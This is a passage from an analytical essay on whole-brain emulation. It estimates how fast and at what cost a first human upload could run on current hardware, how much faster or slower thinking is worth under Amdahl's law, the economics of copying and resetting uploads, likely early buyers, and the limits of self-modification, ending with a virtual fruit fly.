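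Smaller networks have also been slow. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of one human hemisphere with only millions of neurons. Simulating ten seconds of activity takes about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine, so the model runs roughly 90 times slower than real time.

The full-brain version of the LineShine network has the same number of neurons as Lu's but about twice as many synapses, 100 trillion. Feng and colleagues measured its performance in operations per second, not against real time. It sustained 24 quadrillion, about 1 percent of the nodes' theoretical maximum. Such a low share is normal for programs that spend most of their time fetching data, so a computer's advertised speed is a poor guide to how fast an upload would run on it.

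The LineShine team also saved memory in a way no upload could. Because their program draws each synapse at random, it can regenerate the synapse from a short code whenever a spike arrives instead of storing it. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent of the original. A person's synapses are shaped by a lifetime of experience, so an upload would have to store them all. The program's synapses also never change, because the researchers judged there was too little evidence to model plasticity across a whole brain.

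More realistic neurons take much more computing power to simulate. In 2025, a Japanese and American team simulated a mouse's cortex with detailed neurons on Fugaku, K's successor. They used nearly 146,000 nodes to simulate 9 million neurons, about one ten-thousandth of the number in a human brain.

Specialised hardware might do better. Intel's Hala Point system uses chips that calculate only when spikes arrive. It holds 128 billion synapses, so holding a human brain's worth would take more than 1,300 such systems. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are also hard to adapt to spike-driven calculation, because their voltages change continuously.

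On 2026 hardware, a first upload with djbinder's level of detail would probably run at between a thirtieth of human speed and slightly above human speed. It would run slower if it needed a hundred compartments per neuron.

### If the computer is not the last part to arrive

That estimate assumes somebody could make an upload today, but the scan and the neuron model don't exist yet. If they take long enough to develop, there would be a hardware overhang, with more computing power available than an upload needs to run at human speed, and the first upload would be fast.

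Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), later known for his work on the dangers of AI, made an early and extreme version of this forecast in *Upgrading*, a message to an internet mailing list. He predicted that the first upload would run at "days per second, or even years per second". He argued that a brain uses a great deal of memory for the amount of processing it does, so a computer with enough memory to hold one would have far more processing power than was needed to run the brain at normal speed. He also expected uploading to require such advanced nanotechnology that computers would be exotic by then too.

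The first half of the argument has held up well. In the estimate above, memory requires 44,000 chips and arithmetic only 9,000, so a machine big enough to hold a brain has processing power to spare. But the surplus is only a factor of five, and memory traffic uses up most of it, while a day per second is 86,400 times human speed. At that speed, each step would last just over a nanosecond, in which light travels 35 centimetres. The brain's built-in delays would allow more time for distant signals, but the hardware simulating neighbouring neurons would have to be very close together. Yudkowsky's speeds might be possible in a computer the size of a brain, but they are far beyond what a data centre could reach.

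Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely an overhang is by simulating 100,000 possible futures. Each simulation used randomly selected values for the level of detail an emulation needs, a hardware budget between a million and a billion dollars, the path of future computing power, and the dates when scanning and neuroscience would succeed. The first emulation arrived once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

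Computing came last in 56 percent of the futures, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. These shares depend heavily on the assumptions. Using a different set of historical data on computing power lowered computing's share to 32 percent and raised neuroscience's to 51 percent. Sandberg described the model as largely a way of combining his own guesses.

Sandberg measured the overhang by how many human-speed emulations a million dollars of hardware could run on the first day. When computing power was the last requirement to be met, the number was never more than one and could be as low as a thousandth. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the number was most often below a thousand, but it reached billions in about a quarter of those scenarios. The largest numbers came from scenarios in which the brain proved unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough came late, and Sandberg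 was unsure how seriously to take them.

His model required the first emulation to run at human speed, but he noted that a team willing to accept a slower one could succeed earlier. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the first upload is therefore very likely to be slow. Running an emulation at a hundredth of human speed takes about a hundredth of the processing power, provided the brain still fits into memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, so a team that accepted this speed could start about eight years before one that insisted on human speed. Memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold every two years, so if that is the bottleneck, the head start would be nearly 20 years.

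Present evidence suggests that computing power will not be the last requirement for an upload to be met. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the survey, identifies the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Large AI companies already own enough chips for an upload at djbinder's level of detail, while the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre. Computing would become the bottleneck again only if faithful emulation turned out to need much finer detail, such as the states of individual proteins.

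Even a long wait would increase an upload's speed less than it increased raw computing power. If the trends of recent decades continued for another 20 years, a machine with the same number of chips would do about 59,000 times as much arithmetic, but its memory bandwidth would grow only about 110-fold and the capacity of the links between chips about 29-fold. A 44,000-chip machine that could barely run one upload at human speed today might then run about a hundred, or a single upload perhaps 30 times faster than a person.

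## Working out what faster or slower thinking is worth

The value of the first upload's speed depends on how much of a job consists of thinking and on whether anyone can wait for the result. This is true whether the upload thinks 30 times more slowly than a person or, after decades of progress in computing, 30 times faster.

### A room where a year takes a day

Gwern's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* examines the value of speed through a device from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people enter a sealed room and live through a full year while one day passes outside, so they have 365 times as long to think as everyone else.

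Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for such a room. The occupants have only what they brought with them, so a researcher whose laptop fails cannot replace it until the door opens. They also age at the normal rate, so a student who earned a dozen doctorates there while a few weeks passed outside would come out middle-aged. Nobody outside can warn them that they have taken the wrong approach, and programmers cannot test a prototype on customers halfway through the year.

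Many tasks also depend on the outside world. Nobody in the room can cut a customer's hair or run a drug trial. If a company sent its programmers in, it would still have to test, review and distribute their code after they came out. The remaining uses are mostly races in which a head start is worth millions, such as a hedge fund's search for trading strategies, and aging products such as wine. Gwern concludes that a world with many of these rooms would look much like ours, apart from occasional bursts of progress.

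Gwern does not think the same is true of uploads. An upload can communicate with the outside world, rely on ordinary infrastructure, and use options that no human has, and it does not age. These advantages all help a fast upload, but many of them do little for a slow one.

An upload's speed affects how it communicates. At 365 times human speed, it would wait what feels like more than six minutes for a web page that loads in a second, but it could work on something else in the meantime or slow itself down. To an upload running at a thirtieth of human speed, a colleague's reply that takes a day would seem to arrive in 48 minutes, but an hour's conversation by the upload's clock would take up 30 hours of the colleague's time. The upload could not fix this by speeding up, because it would already be running as fast as its computer allows.

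An upload benefits from outside infrastructure to a similar degree at any speed. It can use existing power plants and chip factories, while people in the room would have to bring a year's food and their own power supply. But a slow upload occupies its computer for 30 hours to do one hour's thinking.

An upload's makers can save, copy and alter it whatever speed it runs at, but they need time to find out whether an alteration has worked. If it runs at a thirtieth of human speed, observing a month of its behaviour after each change will take two and a half years.

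Not ageing helps an upload most if it runs at human speed or faster, because it could then stay at its best for longer than any human career. At a thirtieth of human speed, a four-year doctorate would take 120 years. The upload would live to finish it, but its field would have moved on by then. Gwern acknowledges that early uploads might run far below human speed and be uncompetitive research projects.

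### How much of a project is thinking

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described how little a program gains when engineers speed up only part of it. His reasoning also applies to a research project. Suppose thinking takes a share p of the project's time when a human does it, and an upload takes over all the thinking at speed ratio s. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the thinking now takes p/s:

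overall gain = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

A gain of 2 means the project takes half as long. The table compares laboratory work (p = 0.5) with nearly pure thought (p = 0.95). Each project would take a human one year.

| Speed ratio | Gain, p = 0.5 | Time taken | Gain, p = 0.95 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 1.99 | 6 months | 19 | 19 days |
| 5 | 1.67 | 7 months | 4.2 | 3 months |
| 1/30 | 0.065 | 15.5 years | 0.035 | 29 years |
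| 1/120 | 0.017 | 60.5 years | 0.009 | 114 years |

In the laboratory, an upload at 365 times human speed finishes only about a month sooner than one at five times human speed, because faster thinking can never speed up the project by more than a factor of 2. In pure thought the limit is a factor of 20, so extra speed is worth much more. There is no limit to how much a slow upload can delay a project. Even if half the work is waiting for experiments, an upload at 1/120 of human speed makes the project take about 60 times as long. A slow upload does tolerably well only when thinking is a small part of the job. If thinking is 5% of the work (p = 0.05), an upload at 1/30 of human speed makes the project take about two and a half times as long.

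For real projects, p is hard to measure. For *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) asked eight senior researchers about projects they had led. The projects lasted 72 months on average, and 52 of those months (73 percent) went to tasks classed as cognitive. On those figures, an upload running at five times human speed would finish an average project in about 30 months, and one running at a thirtieth of human speed would take about 130 years.

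But Hebenstreit and colleagues count ethics approval and publication as cognitive tasks, though both consist largely of waiting for other people. In one study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer typically spends only about six hours on a paper in each round. Thinking therefore takes up a smaller share of a project than these figures imply, so a fast upload would gain less and a slow one would lose less. Some experiments also have to wait for cells or animals to grow. In the paper's example of a 36-month project, thinking 100 times faster cuts the total to about 12 months. Making laboratory work 25 times faster as well cuts it to 3.6 months, and growth accounts for three of those.

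In a study of more than 100,000 software developers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) found that AI tools had raised coding activity by 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. If we treat those increases as speedups in Amdahl's formula, coding makes up a little over a third of the work of producing a release. This estimate is crude, since developers may also have used the tools to write code they never meant to release.

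The formula also assumes that people keep organising the work in the same way. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of a stage that takes a fifth of a project. Making that stage 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times faster, but the gain would be larger if the same tools also sped up specification and testing. A fast upload could likewise take on more of a project over time. A sensible manager would give a slow upload only the questions that nobody else could answer, which would limit both the delay and the upload's contribution.

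In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland challenge the idea that slowing thinking down does much more harm than speeding it up does good. They imagine an AI company whose staff get one week to do research, while a normal company's staff get a year. This is like thinking at a fiftieth of human speed. The company also has a fifth as many staff and none of above-average ability, but the same total computing power. They guess that it would make at most about a tenth of the normal company's progress. Aliens who had always thought 50 times more slowly than humans would be badly wrong to suppose that extra speed would do little for them, and on this argument humans could be making the same mistake about thinking faster than they do now.

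By Amdahl's formula, the gain from faster thinking depends on how much of a project's time is spent thinking. If a project takes half a year of waiting and half a year of human thinking, the aliens would need 25 years for the thinking, or 98 percent of their total time. Reaching human speed would make the project about 25 times faster, but a further fiftyfold increase would only about double its speed again. Human researchers who spend half their time waiting have less to gain from speed than the aliens do, though mathematicians may be closer to the aliens' position.

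### Being faster and being cleverer

Speed and intelligence are easy to confuse, because a faster thinker gets more right answers in a given time. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, in which rapidly growing computing resources let minds running on computers think faster and faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which the minds themselves become far more capable than humans.

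Uploads can think faster without becoming cleverer. Hutter imagines a virtual society of uploads whose owners use all their extra computing power to run the people and their surroundings faster by the same factor. Because both speed up equally, the inhabitants notice nothing unless they look out at the real world, which seems to have slowed down. People outside see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it.

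A faithful upload running at a thirtieth of human speed is as intelligent as the original person. It would play chess by post as well as the original, but would lose on time in a tournament. Hutter points out that slowing a thinker down has the same effect as speeding up its surroundings, so it receives more information for each decision. Its decisions can then be better informed, if it can absorb the information. A slow upload might struggle to do so, since a year's worth of new papers would arrive every 12 days of its own time.

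The speed explosion rests on an argument by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, which Hutter also discusses. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. If the researchers run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the infinite series of doublings would finish in four years. Physical limits would stop it well before then. For researchers who start at a thirtieth of human speed, the first doubling takes 60 years and the whole series takes 120. If human engineers doubled computer speed every two years, they would bring the same uploads up to human speed in about ten years. Slow uploads therefore could not start a speed explosion until people had made them faster.

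### Work that suits a slow mind

A slow upload could still do useful work on questions that weren't urgent and that nobody else was likely to answer first. An upload of someone with unique knowledge, such as a scholar who had left decades of unpublished notes, might be worth consulting even if each answer took weeks. An upload could also serve as a trustee of a long-lived fund. At a thirtieth of human speed, it would have about 12 days of thought a year, enough for a few careful decisions.

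The upload would probably be most valuable as an object of study. Neuroscientists could record every simulated neuron while it recalled a face or solved a puzzle, and a test that lasted one minute for the upload would take half an hour to run. Studying how it learned over several weeks would take years, so slowness would most hinder research into long-term memory.

An owner might also slow an upload down to save money while waiting for better hardware. According to Hanson's *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, down to at least a millionth of human speed. The saving eventually stops because, as Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, the upload's memory has to hold the whole brain however slowly it runs. Hanson estimated that this would make further slowing pointless at some speed between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth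 of human speed.

In a data centre the saving would stop much sooner, because the size of the machine depends on memory rather than arithmetic. Running the upload more slowly would save some electricity but would not free any chips unless the owner moved the brain to cheaper storage.

### Why copies do not make up for slowness

Thirty copies at a thirtieth of human speed do as many hours of thinking a day as one person. They can replace that person only if they can divide the work. Suppose the copies can share out a fraction d of the thinking, and one mind has to do the rest in order. With N copies, the thinking takes

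((1 − d) + d/N)/s

times as long as it would take one human. If d = 0.9 and s = 1/30, thirty copies take 3.9 times as long as the human, and even an unlimited number would take three times as long. Copies at this speed can match one person only when less than a thirtieth of the thinking has to happen in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same form of equation to people working with AI agents, and treats the new part of a problem as the part that extra workers cannot speed up. Extra workers can still handle more routine problems at once, so slow copies would suit a large backlog of separate cases better than one hard problem.

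Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of steps. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems require such a chain however many processors work on them, though nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues add that this applies to the hardest cases of a problem, and that a good approximation may need far fewer steps. Copies might therefore do better in practice than the theory suggests.

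Copies of one person also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that two research teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one team would. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Trammell is writing about AI systems, which developers may learn to make more varied, but copies of a single upload would all start with the same education and blind spots. Their shared knowledge and work habits would give them one advantage over a newly hired team.

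Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a research company's progress grows as the 0.7 power of its staff between 800 and 4,000 people, and as the 0.3 power between 4,000 and 200,000. If progress is also proportional to thinking speed, making up for a thirtyfold loss of speed would take about 130 times as many researchers with the first exponent and about 84,000 times as many with the second. These exponents are guesses, and a small team might divide its work more easily than a large company. But even with the first exponent, it would take about 130 uploads to replace one human researcher, and the world's entire stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 could hold only about 900 uploads.

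## Pricing an upload's work and finding who would pay

Every copy of an upload needs its own share of a data centre, so the price of its work depends first on the cost of that hardware. That price has to be competitive with an employee's salary, unless the upload can do something no employee can.

### What an hour of thought costs

The price per person-hour is the cost of one hour of an upload's working time, measured by its own clock. If N chips run the upload, each chip costs r dollars an hour, and the speed ratio is s, then

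price per person-hour = N × r / s

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder assumes the upload runs on 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour in total. An hour of the upload's thinking therefore costs $40,000 at human speed, or $8,000 at five times human speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the upload costs 40 to 200 times as much as the person it might replace.

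A slow upload costs much more per hour of work because it occupies the same machine for longer. At 1/120 of human speed, the pace of Lu's slowest run, an upload on djbinder's machine would cost $4.8 million per person-hour, or 24,000 times the professional's fee. A 40-hour working week would take 200 days and cost $192 million.

Both of djbinder's inputs look low for a first upload. Without pruning, the machine needs about 44,000 chips, not 20,000. Rents have also gone up. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November, though the price depends on how it is measured. A month earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for actual transactions and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates.

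At $2.95 per chip per hour, a machine with 44,000 chips costs about $130,000 an hour. An upload running at human speed would cost 650 times as much as the professional. At a thirtieth of human speed, it would cost $3.9 million per person-hour.

An owner could save money by buying the chips instead of renting them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000. At that price, 44,000 chips cost $1.1 billion, about the same as one year's rent. That comes to $33,000 an hour over four years of continuous use. The owner would also have to pay for servers, networking, electricity and a building, but even without those, an upload running at human speed would cost more than 160 times as much as the professional.

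### When the price would match a salary

Suppose the price of an upload's work halves every h years while salaries stay the same. If P is today's price per person-hour and w is the hourly cost of a human worker, then

years to break even = h × log₂(P/w)

The price must halve 5.3 times to close djbinder's 40-fold gap and 7.6 times to close the 200-fold gap. If it halves every two years, the upload breaks even in about 11 to 15 years.

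AI chips have recently improved slightly faster than that. Epoch AI found that since 2023 the average dollar spent on them has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, which halves the cost of computing every 1.7 years. At that rate the wait is about 9 to 13 years. The estimate rests on only three years of data, and performance per dollar improved little until mid-2024, then rose rapidly as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch's range for the halving time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, so the 200-fold gap could take anywhere from 11 to 18 years to close. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found halving times of 2.46 years for graphics processors in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, which would close the same gap in 19 and 16 years respectively.

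But all these trends measure arithmetic, while memory determines how many chips an upload needs. Epoch's 2026 figure also relies on advertised peak speeds, which brain models cannot approach. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured memory separately for Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. Across all these chips, arithmetic per dollar grew by 31 to 41 percent a year, depending on numerical precision, but memory per dollar grew by only 9 percent. Among the best chips of each year, memory per dollar grew by 5.8 percent a year.

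The table shows how long each gap would take to close. The last two columns use Epoch's 49 percent a year for arithmetic and the 9 percent a year for memory.

| Upload | Price per person-hour | Multiple of $200 | Years if price halves every two years | Years at the arithmetic trend | Years at the memory trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips at $2, five times human speed | $8,000 | 40 | 11 | 9 | 43 |
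| 20,000 chips at $2, human speed | $40,000 | 200 | 15 | 13 | 61 |
| 44,000 chips at $2.95, human speed | $130,000 | 650 | 19 | 16 | 75 |
| 20,000 chips at $2, 1/120 of human speed | $4.8 million | 24,000 | 29 | 25 | 117 |

If memory sets the price, the wait is more than four times as long as the trend in arithmetic implies. Current rents are some evidence for the slower trend. Nvidia's B300, released three years after the H100, holds 270 gigabytes and rented for $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes. An upload that needs 3.5 petabytes would fit on about 13,000 of these chips and cost $141,000 an hour, slightly more than on H100s. Part of the premium probably reflects a shortage, and AI companies will pay extra for arithmetic that an upload would use less.

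The last column is probably too pessimistic in one respect. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, so a fair comparison should let salaries rise too. If they rise by 3 percent a year, the 650-fold gap closes in 56 years instead of 75. Engineers might also design a machine around cheaper memory. The trend for the cheaper memory that some of these chips use is only a little better, at 11.4 percent a year, so most of the gain would have to come from a different design.

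The first upload may also arrive long after 2026, since Schons has guessed that it could come in the late 2040s, and possibly decades later. If the arithmetic trend held until 2048, the 650-fold gap would close well before then, and the work of an upload arriving that year would cost about a tenth of the professional's fee. At the memory trend, it would still cost about 98 times the fee. The first upload's commercial prospects therefore depend less on how fast chips calculate than on the price of keeping several petabytes in fast memory.

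If AI systems have made thinking cheaper by then, the upload will have a lower price than a salary to match.

### What the simple price leaves out

The calculation so far treats an upload as an ordinary employee who lives in a data centre. In *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, Kaufman (2013) says he took roughly this view as a teenager and later decided that it undersold emulation "by quite a lot", because an owner can run the same saved person many times, from the same moment, on different problems. He had originally thought of running people faster or slower, keeping backups and sending them into space, and found the idea interesting but "not hugely important". He did not think the speed of thought was what limits good ideas, and people rarely need to restore a backup.

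Kaufman traces most of these uses to Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which considers what groups of copies could do if their members were willing to be deleted. How much each use is worth depends on the job.

#### Copying a trained worker

A company that needs a hundred more specialists could train one upload and copy it instead of finding or training a hundred people. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson expects employers to settle on an efficient scale of training, at which copies of one intensely trained worker do all the jobs of a certain type.

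Sharing training among copies saves only a modest part of the cost of a whole career. Suppose a profession takes 20,000 hours to learn and its members then work for 60,000 hours. Training adds a third to the hours worked, so sharing it among any number of copies could cut the total cost by at most a quarter.

The saving is larger when a job needs a lot of preparation for a little work. If an investigation takes 1,000 hours of reading for every 100 hours of useful analysis, a human paid $200 an hour costs $2,200 per useful hour. An upload could read the material once and then split into 100 copies, each doing 100 hours of analysis. If each copy runs at human speed on 44,000 chips, a useful hour costs $143,000, which is 65 times the human price instead of 650.

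To get that tenfold improvement, the owner needs 100 investigations that draw on the same reading and have to start at about the same time. If they came one after another, one human could do the reading once and then work through them. The copies would also occupy 4.4 million chips, about a ninth of djbinder's estimate of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026.

#### Saving a rested state

People do their best work for only part of the day. Shulman suggests saving an upload regularly, finding the moment when it was most productive, and starting a copy from that moment for each short task. The owner deletes the copy when the task is done. For longer work, the upload first learns what it needs to know, and the owner then saves a new starting point. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

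The simple price already includes part of that gain, because it assumes that every hour of running is an hour of work. But an upload that faithfully reproduces a person would get tired and need sleep. If it worked 40 hours of a 168-hour week, the owner would pay for 4.2 hours of running for each hour of work, and the price at human speed would rise from $130,000 to about $545,000. An employee's time off costs the employer much less, because the employee pays for their own food and housing. Resetting the upload to a rested state mainly brings the price back to $130,000.

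Any further gain comes from the difference between a good hour and an average one. If the saved state is twice as productive as the professional's average hour, the 650-fold gap falls to 325-fold. The arithmetic trend would produce the same halving in less than two years, or the memory trend in eight years. Shulman himself compares the effect to a one-time multiplier.

Resetting is quick enough to be practical, because each chip has to reload only its own 80 gigabytes, which would take eight seconds at ten gigabytes a second. Keeping what the copy learned is harder. Hanson objects that a workforce of brief copies would innovate much less, because workers adapt to their jobs and there may be no easy way to merge the adapted minds afterwards. A copy can leave notes for the next one before it is deleted, but it can't pass on the practised judgement that makes an experienced worker valuable.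 The method therefore suits self-contained tasks, such as checking a proof or reviewing a contract, better than work in which each day builds on the last.

#### Giving copies different assumptions

It is hard to think through a plan while remaining unsure of the facts behind it. Kaufman suggests firmly telling some copies of an upload that a proposition is true and others that it is false, so each can work out the consequences without hedging. A plan that depends on three uncertain facts has eight true-or-false combinations. Spending five hours of an upload's time on each would take 40 person-hours and cost $5.2 million at human speed.

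A manager can already do something similar by giving two groups of staff opposite assumptions. Copies have an advantage because they share the same knowledge and temperament, so any difference in their conclusions comes from the assumption and from chance. But an upload that knows how its owner uses copies has good reason to doubt any assurance it gets. The owner could get around this by running a state saved before the upload learned of the practice, but that means deceiving someone who never agreed to it.

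#### Running perfect controls

Ordinary trials need many volunteers because people differ. Kaufman points out that with uploads, the treated and control groups can be copies of the same person, which should greatly reduce the noise and cost of finding out what works in education, motivation and productivity.

The reduction in noise is easy to estimate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size δ when results vary with a standard deviation σ, a simple trial needs about

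n = 16σ²/δ²

subjects in each group. An effect a fifth as large as the standard deviation needs 400 people per group. If copies that start from the same state remove 90 percent of the variance, 40 per group are enough. The trial still needs more than one run of each kind, because a single difference might be a fluke.

Testing on copies would be cheaper than testing on volunteers only once hardware became cheaper. A one-hour test on 80 copies at human speed would cost $10.4 million, while paying 800 volunteers $50 each would cost $40,000. Testing a 100-hour course on the copies would cost about $1 billion. The result would also apply to only one mind until somebody repeated the experiment on other people.

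Shulman describes a more ambitious version, in which an owner trains thousands or millions of copies in different ways and starts the next generation from the best. One generation of 1,000 copies, each trained for 1,000 hours, would cost $130 billion at today's prices. If they all ran at once, they would need 44 million chips, slightly more than the world has.

Copying and resetting could be very valuable once uploads are cheap. For the first upload, though, the gains on most work are too small to make up for how much more it costs than a human worker's salary, and the largest gains require running many copies, which nobody can yet afford.

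### Whether anyone would agree to it

All these uses assume that the upload agrees to them. Some people dislike the idea of several versions of themselves diverging through separate experiences. Being deleted after an hour's work is even harder to accept, and an upload that objected could refuse to work.

People disagree about whether deleting a copy amounts to death when another copy continues. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a device that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed, or leaned towards believing, that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. Someone who accepts survival there might see deleting a recent copy as similar to losing the memory of an evening. The survey did not directly cover deleting copies, and a copy about to be deleted faces a different prospect from a traveller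 who expects to arrive. Shulman adds that people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of dying for their country.

The usual reply to the objection is that a few willing people would be enough. A job that only one human worker in a million would accept stays almost entirely unfilled, but copies of one willing upload could fill every vacancy for which it has the skills and the owner has the computers. Competition would also favour willing uploads, since their labour would be cheaper.

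Shulman and Hanson disagree about how unusual the people willing to be copied would have to be. Shulman expects the advantage to go to groups whose members share aims and sacrifice themselves for them. Hanson thinks ordinary contracts would be enough. Before being copied, a person could agree to the terms, including how much each copy has to live on and that its life ends when it can no longer pay. Each copy would then begin as someone who had just consented, which makes the agreement more credible than most, although a copy could still change its mind later.

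At early prices, an owner could avoid the problem by storing copies instead of deleting them. djbinder uses a cloud storage price of about $20 per terabyte per month, so a 3.5-petabyte upload would cost $70,000 a month to store, about as much as running it for half an hour. The owner could promise to keep each copy for a year, and possibly run it again, for the price of six and a half hours' work. That would make a one-hour job more than seven times as expensive, but copies that differ by only an hour's experience share nearly all their data, so storing only the changes should cost far less.

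The reply works only if the willing people have the skills that buyers want, which is a problem when the buyer needs one particular expert. Even with many volunteers, a government could also ban the practice if it regarded deletion as killing or unpaid copies as slaves.

### Who would pay the early price

Some buyers do not compare an upload with a $200 professional, because they want something a professional cannot provide.

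Science is the most natural of these markets. Schons argues that brain emulations would combine the realism of living brains with the ease of altering a computer model. But running one upload all year on 44,000 rented chips would cost $1.1 billion. djbinder puts the world's annual spending on basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion, but notes that $2 to $4 billion may be more realistic. Laboratories would more likely share the machine and buy hours, as astronomers share telescopes. The $775 million that NASA spent on one Shuttle mission in 2010 would pay for about 6,000 hours.

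A government or a large company might fund an upload for prestige. Running one continuously would cost much less than the $5 billion, in 2010 dollars, that the United States spent on the Space Shuttle in a year with no flights. Such a sponsor would want the upload to exist and impress visitors, and would have little need for a second.

Wealthy people who hope to survive death might pay even more. Someone with $10 billion, earning 5 percent a year, could afford to run at human speed for about ten and a half hours a day at current rents. But they would have a strong reason to wait. Storing the upload costs about $840,000 a year, less than a thousandth of the cost of running it, and the upload would not notice the delay. If the owner reinvested the income for 20 years while memory became 9 percent cheaper each year, the fortune would then buy about 15 times as many hours per year. The main reasons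 to run sooner would be to see living relatives and to avoid depending on others to restart the machine. Most of these customers would therefore pay for a scan and storage. Those who did run would be buying hours for themselves and would not need to sell their work.

A firm might hire an upload for knowledge that nobody else has. Forty hours of its work at human speed would cost $5.2 million. That would be worth spending on a $1 billion decision if the advice raised the chance of choosing correctly by more than about half a percentage point. At a thirtieth of human speed, the same advice would take 50 days and cost $156 million, so it would have to raise the chance by almost 16 points.

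Few experts would be worth the cost of uploading. While an expert is healthy, a firm can pay them many times their usual fee and still spend far less than it would on an upload. Scanning would also destroy the expert's brain, so the firm could no longer choose the cheaper option of hiring the living person. The best candidates are experts who are already dying and whose knowledge would otherwise be lost, though their value would fall as their field advanced.

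Shulman's account of treaties suggests that governments might also pay for an upload's work. Two hostile states could inspect each other's weapons more thoroughly if the inspectors could not carry secrets home. An upload could examine a site, report only whether the other side had broken the agreement, and then have its memory of the visit erased by being reset, which is impossible with a human inspector. Ten hours of inspection would cost $1.3 million at human speed, which a government could easily afford. The two sides would still have to trust the computer, so Shulman proposes that both inspect the program and limit the inspectors to short public messages.

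Even on generous assumptions, these buyers would form a small market. If laboratories bought 5,000 hours a year, two governments each ran one upload continuously, and firms commissioned 500 consultations of 40 hours, they would together buy about 42,500 hours a year for $5.5 billion. That equals the work of 21 full-time employees, while the test for wide use requires the work of a million. Reaching that size at human speed would take 44 billion H100s, about 1,100 times the estimated stock at the end of 2026.

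On those figures, the first upload would be a showpiece with a few serious customers, somewhat like the Shuttle. It would have more freedom to set its price than the Shuttle programme had, because some of its buyers would have no alternative. Theft would be less of a worry than it might become later. Shulman expects an enormous incentive to pirate productive uploads, but a thief would need a large data centre to run an early one.

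Small early markets sometimes pay for the improvements that create larger ones. Upload customers could do little to make chips cheaper. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures, so another $5.5 billion a year would hardly affect the industry's plans. The same money could have more effect if it were spent on improving the emulation itself. If researchers found that they could discard half of the stored data without changing the person, the emulation would immediately need half as many chips. Cheaper memory would take about eight years to produce the same saving.

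## Judging what self-modification could achieve

An upload that costs hundreds of times a professional's fee would be easier to sell if its owner could make it cleverer. How much the owner could improve it depends on how well people understand the brain. The table lists five levels, starting with an emulation that keeps no lasting memories.

| Level | What its makers need to know | Plausible result |
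|---|---|---|
| No lasting learning | How neurons respond from moment to moment | Less able than the original person |
| Ordinary learning | How synapses change over minutes, days and years | As able as the original person |
| Trivial changes | Which settings they can alter safely | Small gains, mostly in alertness and mood |
| Added or replaced modules | How parts of the brain exchange information | Useful gains in speed or on particular tasks |
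| Redesign | How the brain produces intelligence | Unknown, possibly very large |

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, but an upload could hardly improve itself without it, because it would forget each experiment within minutes.

### Flies and worms that cannot learn

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. In its video, a virtual fruit fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain is the 2024 Berkeley model, which has simple neurons and about 50 million synapses. Another group had published the body, which has 87 joints.

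Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into signals to the fly's sensory neurons and updates the brain. It then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands to the body. Their firing sets how fast the fly walks, which way it turns, and whether it grooms or feeds. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, generate the leg movements. Eon Systems chose the links between brain and body by hand. The fly also has a simulated visual system, but the company describes its activity as "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. Plasticity, learning and hormones are largely missing, so the fly can't become hungry or remember where it last ate.

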